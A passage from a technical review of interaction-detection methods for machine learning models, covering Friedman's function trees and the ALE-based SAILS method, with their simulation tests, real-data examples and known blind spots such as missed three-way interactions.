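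To check for such cases, Friedman replaces the fixed average in each term with an average conditional on the values of the retained factors. In the example, this changes the curve for x1 from 1.5·x1 to 1.25·x1 + 0.25·x1³, which would reveal the problem. In all of Friedman's applications, the two versions gave nearly identical results.

Higher-order interactions can still hide in the averages. One simulated function includes the term

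15·(x4 + 0.4)·(x5 − 0.6)·(x6 + 0.2)

where x6 averages zero. The coefficient of x4·x5 is 3 on average, but 33 when x6 is 2 and −27 when x6 is −2. Friedman's plots show a weak pair interaction overall and strong, opposite ones at the two extremes.

The main benefit is speed. For a simulation with 30 inputs, Friedman estimates that computing every component of up to four inputs by brute force would take 36 days on a laptop. Using the numerator of H²_j to discard inputs that do not interact leaves six inputs and reduces the time to 30 minutes. A function tree takes 14.5 seconds to build, and the search then takes half a second.

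In that simulation, 20 of the inputs had correlations of 0.5 with each other. The tree found every true effect and assigned little or no strength to effects that were not there. Its error was 0.062 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.147 for boosted trees and 0.174 for a random forest. In data from a simulated robot arm, two of the 32 inputs explained 97% of the variance. In 241,600 timings of matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, the tree found a strong four-way interaction. It was mainly a very large slowdown when two settings were at their highest values and two others were at their lowest.

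The bicycle rental results warrant more caution. The strongest three-way interaction involves the hour, the day of the week and whether it is a working day. Friedman notes that no Saturday or Sunday in the data is a working day, but some of the partial dependence functions used to compute this interaction average over working Sundays.

A function tree can also describe another model if it is fitted to that model's predictions. In the simulation, a function tree fitted to the boosted trees' predictions recovered the true structure well. One fitted to the random forest's predictions showed several three-way interactions that the true function lacks. It matched the forest's predictions closely, so these interactions probably came from the forest rather than from errors in the function tree's approximation.

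### SAILS

*SAILS* (Surrogate-based Analysis of Interactions via Local effect Smooths), which Timo Heiß and colleagues published in June 2026, starts from ALE instead of partial dependence. It is meant to show the form of an interaction as well as its presence.

If x1 is fixed, the slope of f with respect to x1 can differ between cases only because of interactions. For example, the slope of f = x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2 is 3·x1² + 0.5·x2, which varies only with x2 when x1 is fixed. SAILS takes the slopes that ALE computes for the cases in each interval of x1 and fits an additive model that predicts them from the other inputs. A non-flat curve for x2 in this model indicates an interaction between x1 and x2.

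SAILS uses significance tests to decide whether a curve is flat and combines the results across intervals. Heiß and colleagues call the resulting p-values a heuristic, because the slopes come directly from f and contain no random noise. The curves also show the type of interaction. If they are the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x1. If they differ only by a scaling factor, the interaction is a function of x1 times a function of the other input. Adding up the curves over the intervals recovers the interaction.

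Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on known formulas with nine inputs, using 1,000 cases and 30 repetitions. It detected interactions reliably even when inputs were correlated. For example, it found no interaction for an input that had no effect on f but a correlation of about 0.85 with x1. It also identified every interaction type correctly when the inputs were independent and interacted only in pairs. Strong correlations, or interactions of three or more inputs, made the test for products unreliable or impossible to compute.

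In a boosted tree model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, solar radiation interacted with all six other inputs. For example, consumption was higher when both radiation and temperature were low, which is consistent with a need for light and heating at the same time. The true function is unknown, so this shows only that the result is plausible.

The additive models can miss an interaction of three inputs entirely. For f = x1 + x1·x2·x3 with independent inputs that average zero, the slope in x1 is 1 + x2·x3, and its best additive approximation is the constant 1. SAILS would find no interaction with x1, just as H would detect none for any pair. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how much of the variation in the slopes the additive models explain. They would explain none of it in this example, but they explained 96% in the electricity model.
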